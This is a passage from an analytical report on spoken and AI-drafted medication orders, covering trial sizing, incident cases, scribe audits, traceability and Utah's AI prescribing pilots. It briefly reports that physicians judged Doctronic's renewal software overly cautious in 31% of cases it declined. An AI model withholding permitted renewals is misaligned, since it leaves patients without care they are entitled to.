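The result could depend on the definition of an error. Lampe, Grosser and colleagues (2024) found in *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support* that studies of decision support use such varied measures that their results are hard to compare. A sensible main outcome would be an order with a wrong drug, dose, route or frequency, or a drug that the patient should not have. Missing durations should be a separate outcome, since a compulsory duration field almost guarantees a good score. Pharmacists should judge all the orders in the same layout, so that they can't tell which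 were spoken.

When doctors give up on dictating an order and type it instead, that order should still count in the spoken group. If the researchers left these orders out, they would test speech only on the orders where it worked. The London comparison is similarly limited to orders where prescribers chose to use the tool.

To estimate the size of the trial, suppose that 7% of typed orders contain an error, as under standard practice in London, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 5% with speech. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of orders needed on each side is:

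n = 7.85 × [0.07 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.95] ÷ (0.07 − 0.05)² ≈ 2,210

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of success. This formula treats every order as independent, but a doctor who misunderstands one drug will get it wrong repeatedly. The researchers therefore have to multiply *n* by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (orders per prescriber − 1) × similarity

Similarity is 0 if two orders from the same doctor are no more likely to match, in having or not having an error, than orders from two different doctors. It is 1 if they always match. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a similarity of about 0.006. Their outcome depended largely on the patient's illness, but prescribing errors depend more on the doctor's habits, so a higher value seems prudent. The table shows the results with 40 orders per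 prescriber.

| Similarity | Design effect | Orders on each side | Prescribers on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2,210 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 1.78 | 3,934 | 99 |
| 0.05 | 2.95 | 6,520 | 163 |

With the middle value, each of the six groups would need 33 prescribers, or 198 prescribers and 7,920 orders in total. The comparisons for structure and for checking each use only four of the groups, so they could reliably detect only a larger fall, from 7% to about 4.6%. That is probably acceptable, because experiments with guided ordering have found much larger effects. Testing whether speech helps more when warnings are on would take about six times as many orders if the benefit of speech differed by two percentage points between the groups with and without warnings.

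Many hospitals would want voice interfaces for their speed and would be satisfied if they caused no extra errors, but showing this takes a larger trial. Suppose both methods produce errors in 7% of orders, and the hospital wants to rule out an increase of more than one percentage point with 95% confidence. To have an 80% chance of doing so, the trial would need about 14,300 orders on each side, from some 360 prescribers.

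None of these trials would be large enough to show whether voice interfaces prevent serious harm. Simulations run after the Penda trial suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in rare events such as death or hospital admission.

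## Incident reports, record audits and the traceability of spoken orders

Harm that is too rare for a trial to detect can still show up in incident reports, in which staff describe something that went wrong or nearly did. A good report traces how the failure happened and may reveal a weak point that nobody had thought to test. It can't show how often the failure happens, because the number of reports depends on much more than the error rate:

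reports = orders × error rate × share of errors that someone notices × share of those that someone reports

A hospital that receives ten reports may have had ten errors or a thousand.

In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed physicians' comments on an ambient drafting tool, or AI scribe, at a large American hospital system. The physicians used it in 50,123 consultations. Of the 470 physicians, 415 sent no written comments, while one sent 151 of the 467 comments. Problems with medicines, such as misspelled names, wrong doses and vague instructions for tapering a drug, made up 18.5% of the comments about safety. The comments are good evidence that such errors occur in real care, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate, since many physicians may correct a draft without reporting the error.

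### Procarbazine instead of prochlorperazine

A 2024 bulletin from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an affiliate of ECRI that collects reports of medication errors, describes a spoken order that went wrong:

1. A prescriber wanted to give a patient prochlorperazine, a drug for nausea, into a vein, and spoke a drug name to the ordering software.
2. The software displayed a list of medicines with ready-made doses, routes and frequencies.
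3. The prescriber selected procarbazine, a chemotherapy drug, at 50 mg by mouth once a day.
4. A pharmacist saw that the patient had no history of cancer and had not seen a cancer specialist, so the pharmacist phoned to ask what the drug was for.
5. The prescriber cancelled the order and entered prochlorperazine, 5 mg into a vein as needed.

The wrong order differed from the intended one in drug name, dose, route and frequency. The prescriber did not notice these differences before submitting the order, although the hospital expected prescribers to review dictated orders. The pharmacist found the error by asking why the drug had been ordered. An allergy check would have caught the error only if the patient was allergic to procarbazine.

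Nobody knows which name the prescriber said. If the prescriber said the wrong name, a better speech recogniser would not have helped. If the software misrecognised the name, the hospital should test it on this pair of names. If both drugs were on the list and the prescriber picked the wrong one, this was the same selection error that happens with drop-down menus, and the hospital should change how the list displays similar names.

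Neither the pharmacist nor the hospital's medication safety pharmacist knew that prescribers could now order medicines by speech. Staff who don't know that an order was spoken have less reason to suspect a sound-alike name.

### A tenfold insulin dose and a false allergy

*Speech recognition technology translates to patient risk* (2015, updated 2022), an alert from the Joint Commission, the American hospital accreditor, describes a death that followed a dictation error. A woman with diabetes was moving from a hospital to a rehabilitation facility. Her doctor dictated a discharge summary, the hospital sent it abroad for editing, and it came back with 80 units of insulin instead of 8. A nurse passed her details to the facility from this summary instead of from the transfer order and the checked medication list. The facility gave her the wrong dose, which caused brain damage and cardiac arrest.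 In 2012 a jury awarded her family $140 million in punitive damages.

The Joint Commission treats this as a speech recognition case, but the alert does not establish whether the software or the human editor introduced the extra zero. The mistake was in a summary, not an order, so it was not a prescribing error in the usual sense, and a dose check on the original order could not have caught it. A check at the rehabilitation facility might also have missed it, since some people with diabetes need 80 units.

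In another of the alert's examples, a doctor dictated "Allergies: Sulfa (next)" and the software wrote "Allergies: Xopenex". Xopenex is a brand of levalbuterol, an inhaled drug that opens the airways. The record therefore omitted the patient's sulfa allergy and listed a false one in its place.

If someone copies this entry into the coded allergy list, later checks will miss the true allergy, as with the penicillin allergies recorded under penicillamine. An order for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which contains a sulfa drug, will trigger no warning, while an order for levalbuterol during an asthma attack will trigger a needless one. The needless warning could prompt someone to ask the patient and delete the false allergy, but that won't restore the sulfa allergy, and the record contains no sign that it is missing.

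Here, coding the free-text allergy turns a typing oddity into a fact that every later check relies on, although coding such entries is normally an improvement. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, make a similar point about ambient tools, whose notes determine what information other software, including other AI tools, will later use and act on. The Joint Commission also warns that errors in a record often spread.

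### Safeguards for spoken orders

ISMP recommends that hospitals decide which drugs prescribers may order by speech, and change both the software and the way staff work. The table compares the main safeguards ISMP recommends with what happened in the procarbazine case.

| Safeguard | Likely effect on the procarbazine order |
|---|---|
| Consider banning spoken orders for chemotherapy and other high-risk drugs | Would have prevented it, if the software left those drugs off the list |
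| Make prescribers choose from a list, with the same checks as for typed orders | The prescriber made the wrong choice from just such a list |
| Strengthen the checks, for example by asking for the indication | Could have flagged a chemotherapy drug ordered for nausea |
| Have prescribers review each order before submitting it | The hospital already expected this |
| Have pharmacists check that the drug and dose fit the patient's condition | Caught the error |
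| Train everyone who gives or receives spoken orders | Might have made the pharmacist suspect a sound-alike name sooner |

ISMP also advises hospitals to get senior leaders and safety staff to agree before introducing the software, to check the quality of spoken orders regularly, and to report errors to the vendor, the American drug regulator and ISMP. This is expert advice, and the bulletin cites no test of whether it reduces errors. The procarbazine case suggests that restricting drugs and asking for the indication are more reliable than telling prescribers to look carefully.

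### Errors that survived in dictated notes

An audit checks every record in a sample for errors, so unlike a set of incident reports, it can produce an error rate. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 doctors at two American health organisations dictated in 2016. Software transcribed the speech, a transcriptionist edited the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with the original recording.

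| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Errors in medicines | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's transcript | 7.4 | 186 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist's edits | 0.4 | 15 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the doctor | 0.3 | 6 | 7.8% |

One transcript had verapamil, a heart drug, in place of Rapamune, which prevents rejection of a transplanted organ. In another, the doctor listed allergies to furosemide, gabapentin, oxcarbazepine and yellow dye, but the software wrote only "yellow dye". Both reviews missed a third mistake. The doctor had dictated oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain, but the signed note left out "as needed", which changes the opioid from optional to regular use.

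Transcriptionists reduced clinically significant errors from 468 to 41, or by about 91%. Doctors then reduced them to 21, or by about half. When a doctor dictates straight into the record, no transcriptionist edits the text, so the doctor has to catch every error. Doctors might read more carefully if they knew nobody had checked the text first, but this audit can't show whether they would.

These figures are for 2016 software, and speech recognisers have improved a great deal since. The finding that doctors missed half of the remaining errors may hold for longer, because it depends on how people read their own notes.

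### Audits of ambient drafting tools

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial tools and audited the resulting 565 notes. Most of the consultations were existing recordings or transcripts, and the researchers wrote the other 40. AI models searched the notes for errors, then two models from different companies tried to refute each reported error. If the two disagreed, a third model decided.

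Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) contained at least one error that survived this process (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Medicines and allergies formed the largest group, with 111 findings. Several findings often described the same mistake, and the researchers put the number of distinct errors in this group at about 47, or roughly one for every 12 notes. Examples include:

- The doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded half that dose.
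- A patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug.
- The doctor prescribed Cetraben, a skin cream, but the note recorded cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet.
- A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin, which doctors give urgently for a suspected heart attack.

In another consultation, the doctor offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as issued prescriptions. This type of error accounted for 14 findings from only four consultations. It would be particularly dangerous in a tool that drafts orders as well as notes, because the software could recognise both drug names correctly and still create an order the doctor never gave.

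The 31.3% depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model a more lenient instruction, it accepted 79.0% of a sample of possible errors instead of 9.3%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes were judged to contain an error, depending on the standard. Two clinicians, one of them an author, agreed with 32 of the 33 accepted findings they reviewed, but they also judged all 13 rejected findings in their samples to be genuine errors. The strict standard therefore probably left out real mistakes, although clinicians may also tend to agree with any finding they are shown.

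The tools had no access to patient records, which could have shown a known allergy or an existing medicine. The audit also covered drafts that no clinician had corrected, so it doesn't measure the error rate in signed notes.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that 12 of the 20 ambient tools the province approved had recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed when they were evaluated. This doesn't imply that 60% of prescriptions would be wrong, because every vendor processed the same two simulated recordings and one difficult drug name could explain many of the failures. But vendors produced their notes without supervision and could have run the recordings several times, so the tools might do worse in a clinic. Accuracy counted for only 4% of the total score and had no minimum, so a product could record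 the wrong drug and still be approved.

Not every evaluation found such errors. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) compared six tools for primary care and found omissions in the output of all six, but no errors in names or numbers. The results may differ because of the recordings and the reviewers as much as the products.

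### What clinicians and patients notice

*Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of British general practitioners in August 2025, included 141 users of ambient AI. Of these, 55% considered the AI notes better than their usual ones, while 32% reported errors "often" or "always". Twenty (14%) reported errors with significant or critical implications.

Some errors are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic where the software, working in Dutch, turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or "plant care", and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. More worryingly, after a patient described their cancer history, a draft included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy". A cardiologist would not normally give that advice, but it reads like something a doctor might write.

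Patients sometimes notice errors that their doctors have missed. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (Healthwatch, 2026), published in July by England's official patient watchdog, draws on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 voluntarily submitted stories. One patient, who worked in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and was told it was a typo. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026), published at the end of August, describes further cases from the watchdog. One tool replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. A second recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. A third left out an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.

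A patient would probably notice the mention of Prozac, but might not notice if one unfamiliar drug name replaced another. Patients also have less reason to check their notes if they don't know that software wrote them. In the poll, nearly 90% of people who had an appointment in the past year didn't know of any such tool being used, although many of their clinicians may not have used one.

Healthwatch says it is unclear whether these tools make more or fewer errors than clinicians writing their own notes. One vendor's comparison, cited by Fox and colleagues, found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same consultations. Both figures rest on a single yes-or-no rating, but they still show why an audit of AI notes should include human ones. An error rate of one in three would be less concerning if doctors' own notes were nearly as bad.

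### What a complete trail contains

Traceability is the ability to establish, after an error, who ordered what and when, what information they used, and which warnings they saw and overrode. For a spoken order, a complete trail contains the audio or a transcript, the order that the software extracted, the drug code, any warnings, the reason for overriding them, any edits, and a signature with the time. The table shows what each way of ordering normally preserves.

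| Item | Handwritten | Telephoned | Typed | Spoken to a dialogue system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original words | The paper itself | Nothing, unless someone records the call | The entry, but not what the doctor meant to select | Audio and transcript, if the hospital keeps them |
| Extracted order | None until someone copies it | The listener's version | The completed form | The software's version |
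| Drug code | Added during copying | Added during copying | Stored with the order | Stored with the order |
| Warnings | None when the doctor writes | Seen by whoever enters the order | Can be logged | Can be logged |
| Reason for override | A note, if the doctor writes one | Second-hand at best | A menu choice or comment | A spoken or typed comment |
| Edits | Crossings-out, often with no time | Usually lost | Dated versions | Each correction, if the system logs it |
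| Signature | On the paper, perhaps illegible | Added later | Linked to a login | Linked to a login or phone |

If each of the seven items is present for 95% of orders, independently of the others, only about 70% of orders (0.95⁷) have a complete trail.

A weakness of telephoned orders is that a nurse may act on one before the doctor signs it. Zhou and colleagues found that half the doctors' reviews of the dictated notes from 2016 took more than 23 hours, and the longest took 146 days. These figures give some idea of how long a signature can take when a doctor has to come back to a document, but they don't measure delays in signing telephoned prescriptions. A doctor who signs days later may no longer remember whether they said 8 units or 80. A dialogue system can avoid the delay by requiring confirmation before it sends the order.

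A login does not prove who gave an order. If someone else gives one on a doctor's unlocked or borrowed phone, the audit trail will record the wrong person.

### The Grenoble event log

The Grenoble prototype shows what a detailed trail might look like. Kocabiyikoglu and colleagues had the app save every spoken phrase, tap and system response as an "event". For each event, it records whether the user or the system acted, the type of action, the turn in the dialogue, the words and the time in seconds.

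In the published example, a paracetamol session, the participant rejected the finished order. The log records the first request at 40 seconds, a list of matching products at 46, the participant's tap on one of them at 54 and the rejection at 150. An investigator could use these entries to tell a mishearing from a change of mind.

The log entry for the tap records only that the participant chose an item from the list, without naming the item or the alternatives. After a mix-up like the one with procarbazine, an investigator would want to know which products were on the screen and in what order. The log also stores the words the software recognised, which may not be the words the doctor said. The Grenoble researchers could compare the two because they had kept the recordings.

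They designed the log to measure how people used the app, and stored it on each participant's phone. A hospital would need a central copy that users can't alter and that records the patient's identity, any warnings and the comments that justify overriding them. It should also record the software version. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number for any of the three commercial tools they audited, so a hospital using one of them might be unable to reproduce an error after an update.

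### Deleted audio, automatic drafts and disclaimers

If a hospital deletes the recording and keeps only the final order, an investigator cannot tell whether the doctor misspoke or the software misrecognized the words. A transcript is only a partial substitute because it will contain the same recognition errors. But there are good reasons to delete audio. The Auditor General of Ontario describes an unapproved transcription tool that recorded a hospital meeting about patients and automatically sent its notes to current and former staff. A reasonable compromise would be to keep only the few seconds that contain the order, with strict limits on access, until the treatment has ended and any complaint is likely to have been made.

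Automatic drafts create a different gap in traceability, because an ambient tool has to infer what the doctor wants to order. Once the doctor signs the draft, the software's words may appear in the record as the doctor's own. The hospital therefore needs to keep the unedited draft and a list of the doctor's changes. Otherwise, an investigator who finds two antibiotics in a signed note can't tell whether the doctor ordered both or overlooked the software's mistake.

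A signature is weak evidence that anyone read the draft. Ontario's approved tools did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked the notes, and the Auditor General recommended adding such a step. That step would make responsibility clearer, but doctors can click "I have reviewed this note" as quickly as they dismiss a warning. Asking them to confirm each drug and dose separately would provide better evidence but take more time.

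Some hospitals add a standard disclaimer to dictated notes. The Joint Commission reproduces one with a warning about sound-alike errors and an instruction to "recognize, using context, where substitutions have occurred". Because the same disclaimer appears on every note, it does not show which notes contain errors. It also leaves the checking to readers who have not heard the recording and could not tell from context that "Xopenex" had replaced "sulfa".

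### Whether voice ordering improves traceability

Kocabiyikoglu and colleagues argue that paper and verbal orders make care harder to trace, and that entering orders by voice at the bedside would help. This is plausible, but they did not measure it, and no published study appears to have done so.

Most of the gain in traceability over paper or telephone orders would probably come from creating a structured electronic order at the time of the decision, which typing at the bedside would also achieve. Speech adds only the recording, so a hospital that deletes it immediately may end up with an audit trail no better than that of typed orders.

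A hospital could test this by drawing a random sample of orders made in each way and asking an investigator who was not involved in them to reconstruct all seven items. The researchers would compare how many trails were complete, how many were correct and how long each took to reconstruct. They should also plant some known errors, such as a misheard drug name, because even a complete trail can fail to show where a mistake began.

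## Tools now drafting or issuing prescriptions, and the rules for them

In February 2026, two large makers of American medical record systems extended their ambient tools from clinical notes to orders. In Utah, software now renews some prescriptions and issues new ones for acne, and physicians check its work.

### Orders drafted during the consultation

Oracle (2026) announced that its Clinical AI Agent can listen to an appointment and draft orders for new and repeat medicines, tests and follow-up visits, which the doctor then reviews and approves. The tool fills in orders using the patient's earlier orders, the doctor's saved favourites and the organisation's preferences. If a doctor says only "amoxicillin", the tool infers the likely dose, frequency and pharmacy, according to *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features* (Pennic, 2026).

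The Grenoble prototype prompts the doctor for a missing detail, while Oracle's tool fills it in with a likely value. Filling it in is quicker, but it removes the blank field that would have made the doctor think about the dose. To a doctor who usually prescribes 500 mg three times a day, a draft with that dose would look right even when the patient has severe kidney failure and needs less.

Oracle does not mention allergy, interaction or dose checks in its announcement. An approved draft presumably goes through the same checks as a typed order, but a hospital should confirm this with fictitious patient records before switching the function on. It should also find out whether warnings appear while the patient is still in the room. In August, Oracle (2026) added dictation and a function that brings up relevant parts of the record, which could help a doctor spot the kidney disease.

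According to Awesome Capital's blog post *Major EHR vendors expand AI tools* (2026), Epic's AI Charting came out two days after Oracle's order drafting and also listens to the visit and drafts notes and suggested orders in real time. British hospitals may not have order drafting yet, because Digital Health's *Oracle Health's clinical AI agent launches in UK after NHS pilot* (2026) describes Oracle's British product as a tool for drafting notes.

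With all these tools, the doctor's approval is the main defence against the kinds of error that audits have found in ambient notes, but automation bias makes that defence less reliable than it seems.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a licensing agency to relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with extensions possible. Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot, signed the first such agreement for clinical care in October 2025. Its software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a dose. The original list of about 190 eligible drugs included common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but no controlled substances or injections.

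The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the medicine's label.
2. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name on the label to the patient.
3. It queries Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.
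4. It asks the patient about the reason for the drug, side effects, other medicines and supplements, allergies, and recent illnesses and tests.
5. It approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

Using a photograph avoids mishearing similar drug names, such as hydroxyzine and hydralazine, which are both on the list. But the software relies on the patient to report allergies. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that dispensing records lack but a full health record may contain, including blood results, new diagnoses, documented drug reactions and hospital letters stopping a medicine.

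The office considered requiring access to that record, but in May 2026 it recommended that Doctronic only encourage it. Patients could instead have a free video appointment, or decline both and give a reason. The office argued that a requirement would exclude many people, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also argued that pharmacists and telehealth services already renew some prescriptions without a full record.

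That argument is reasonable on access but weaker on safety. The office concedes that past results matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's patients have. It also counts physician review of every renewal as a safeguard, although that review will end if the pilot advances. It says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but in the same memo it proposes blood tests for patients taking apixaban, a blood thinner, or chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

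The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also proposed that the software ask about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned procedures before renewing a blood thinner, and refer the patient to a physician if any answer is yes. The office has since removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache remedies, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

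### What the first results show

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the first five months of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the first reviewer agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When the first reviewer wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician approved the renewal 97% of the time.

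These figures imply about 720 recommended renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first reviewer would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would still lack approval after the second review. Without a physician's check beforehand, all 22 would go to the pharmacy. The method behind the 97% also favored approval, because a second physician reviewed only the cases the first had objected to. A second review of the approved cases might have raised objections too.

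Physicians considered the software overly cautious in 31% of the requests it did not approve. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This would help some patients, but the agreement rates from the first version would no longer apply.

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the software as often as with each other. This is encouraging for ordinary cases, but the physicians judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention an allergy, the physicians could all agree on a renewal that was unsafe.

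The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The disagreements that Doctronic had analysed carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the software. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

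At the launch, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. That figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care visits. Two of the company's founders co-wrote the study, which did not test prescription renewals.

### Objections from physicians

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and argued that every renewal requires a physician to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician was still approving every renewal and that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch.

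That reply deals with the first phase, but physicians are more worried about the later ones. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote in June that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the tool misses important problems or wrongly approves or denies renewals. This is the stronger objection, because a tool with a high overall agreement rate can still make a few dangerous mistakes.

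The office and the board now have a joint working group, and an outside evaluation has since begun. The state originally would have let Doctronic move to the second phase after 250 cases in total, little more than one per drug on the list. It now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines, and the office must approve the move.

A physician's name appears on every prescription, even if that physician has only approved the protocol and never seen the case. Patients can still sue. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting that clause. The office's later contract with Nolla Health, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids such disclaimers.

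### New prescriptions for acne

Nolla's pilot began on 5 October 2026. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients enter basic health information and upload photographs of their face in different lighting. The software analyses the photographs, recommends a treatment and checks in with the patient each week.

The tool can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne, organ impairment or a known contraindication. These checks probably depend heavily on patients' answers, because a photograph of a face can't show an allergy or an early pregnancy.

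The table compares the planned oversight of the two pilots.

| Stage | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Review before issue | Every renewal, until a group of medicines reaches 250 prescriptions | Every prescription for the first 100 patients, by two physicians |
| Review after issue | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | Weekly reviews, for roughly the next 500 patients |
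| Long term | 5–10% of renewals each month | At least 10% of prescriptions each month |

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians will review Nolla's decisions up to the 500th patient and then check a weekly sample. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in its second phase, but the agreement requires a review of all of them.

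Nolla's software must match physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and never miss a mandatory block before it can leave the first stage. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases. Those tests can't show how live patients answer the software's questions, though they may show that it usually picks a suitable cream.

### What 100 or 500 clean cases can show

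Suppose each prescription has the same probability *p* of causing a serious harm, independently of the others. The chance that *n* prescriptions in a row cause none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest risk that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

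| Cases with no harm | Highest risk still compatible with the result | Chance of a clean record if the true risk is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% (1 in 33) | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% (1 in 83) | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% (1 in 167) | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 5% |

Even if the software seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, a sample of 100 cases would probably be clean. For acne creams, where most mistakes cause a rash or a wasted month, 500 clean cases might be enough to continue cautiously. For a blood thinner, 250 clean cases would still be compatible with a serious harm rate of more than one in 100 renewals, which is far too high.

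The rule also assumes that someone notices every harm. If reviewers notice only half, the limits in the second column double. When physicians approve prescriptions in advance, they may correct the software's mistakes before those reach the patient. A lack of harm at that stage reflects the work of both the software and the physicians, so the state should count the software's wrong recommendations instead.

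How well a mandatory block has been tested depends on how many patients should have triggered it. If two of the first 100 applicants are pregnant and the software blocks both, the block could still fail more than three-quarters of the time. Nolla can test the block much better with thousands of invented patients, provided that a fixed rule applies it.

Checking a sample of prescriptions after they are issued is unlikely to catch rare errors quickly. If a company issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one contains a dangerous error, a random 10% sample has a one in ten chance of including it. Complaints from patients and pharmacists may reveal the error sooner.

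### Whether the software counts as a medical device

How much testing a company must do before selling such software depends largely on whether the regulator treats it as a medical device. In the United States, a 2016 law excludes decision support software from that category if it meets four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) discuss. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a drug reference. It must support a health professional's decision, and the professional must be able to independently review the basis for its advice.

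On 6 January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced its 2022 interpretation of these conditions with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single treatment to a clinician, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the FDA made the changes without asking for public comment and that the guidance does not specifically mention AI.

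A penicillin warning that shows the recorded allergy and the drug's class would probably meet all four conditions. An ambient draft with an inferred dose is a harder case, because the doctor would need to see where the dose came from.

The Utah tools deal directly with patients, and the FDA generally treats decision support for patients as a medical device, according to the CITI Program, which provides training on research rules. However, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Utah. In practice, the state's agreements determine how much testing these products need.

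Stanciuc reports that Britain's medicines and devices regulator published new guidance in August 2026 but had not classified AI scribes as medical devices by the end of that month. The 27 scribes in use in England were therefore outside the system that tests devices for safety and effectiveness before use. Leaving scribes unclassified is easier to defend for a tool that only writes notes than for one that suggests a dose the doctor never mentioned.

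European Union law is stricter about prescribing checks than US law. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under an earlier directive, that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. Under the current Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. A company could therefore sell an allergy check in the United States without a device review but need an outside assessment to sell the same check in the EU.
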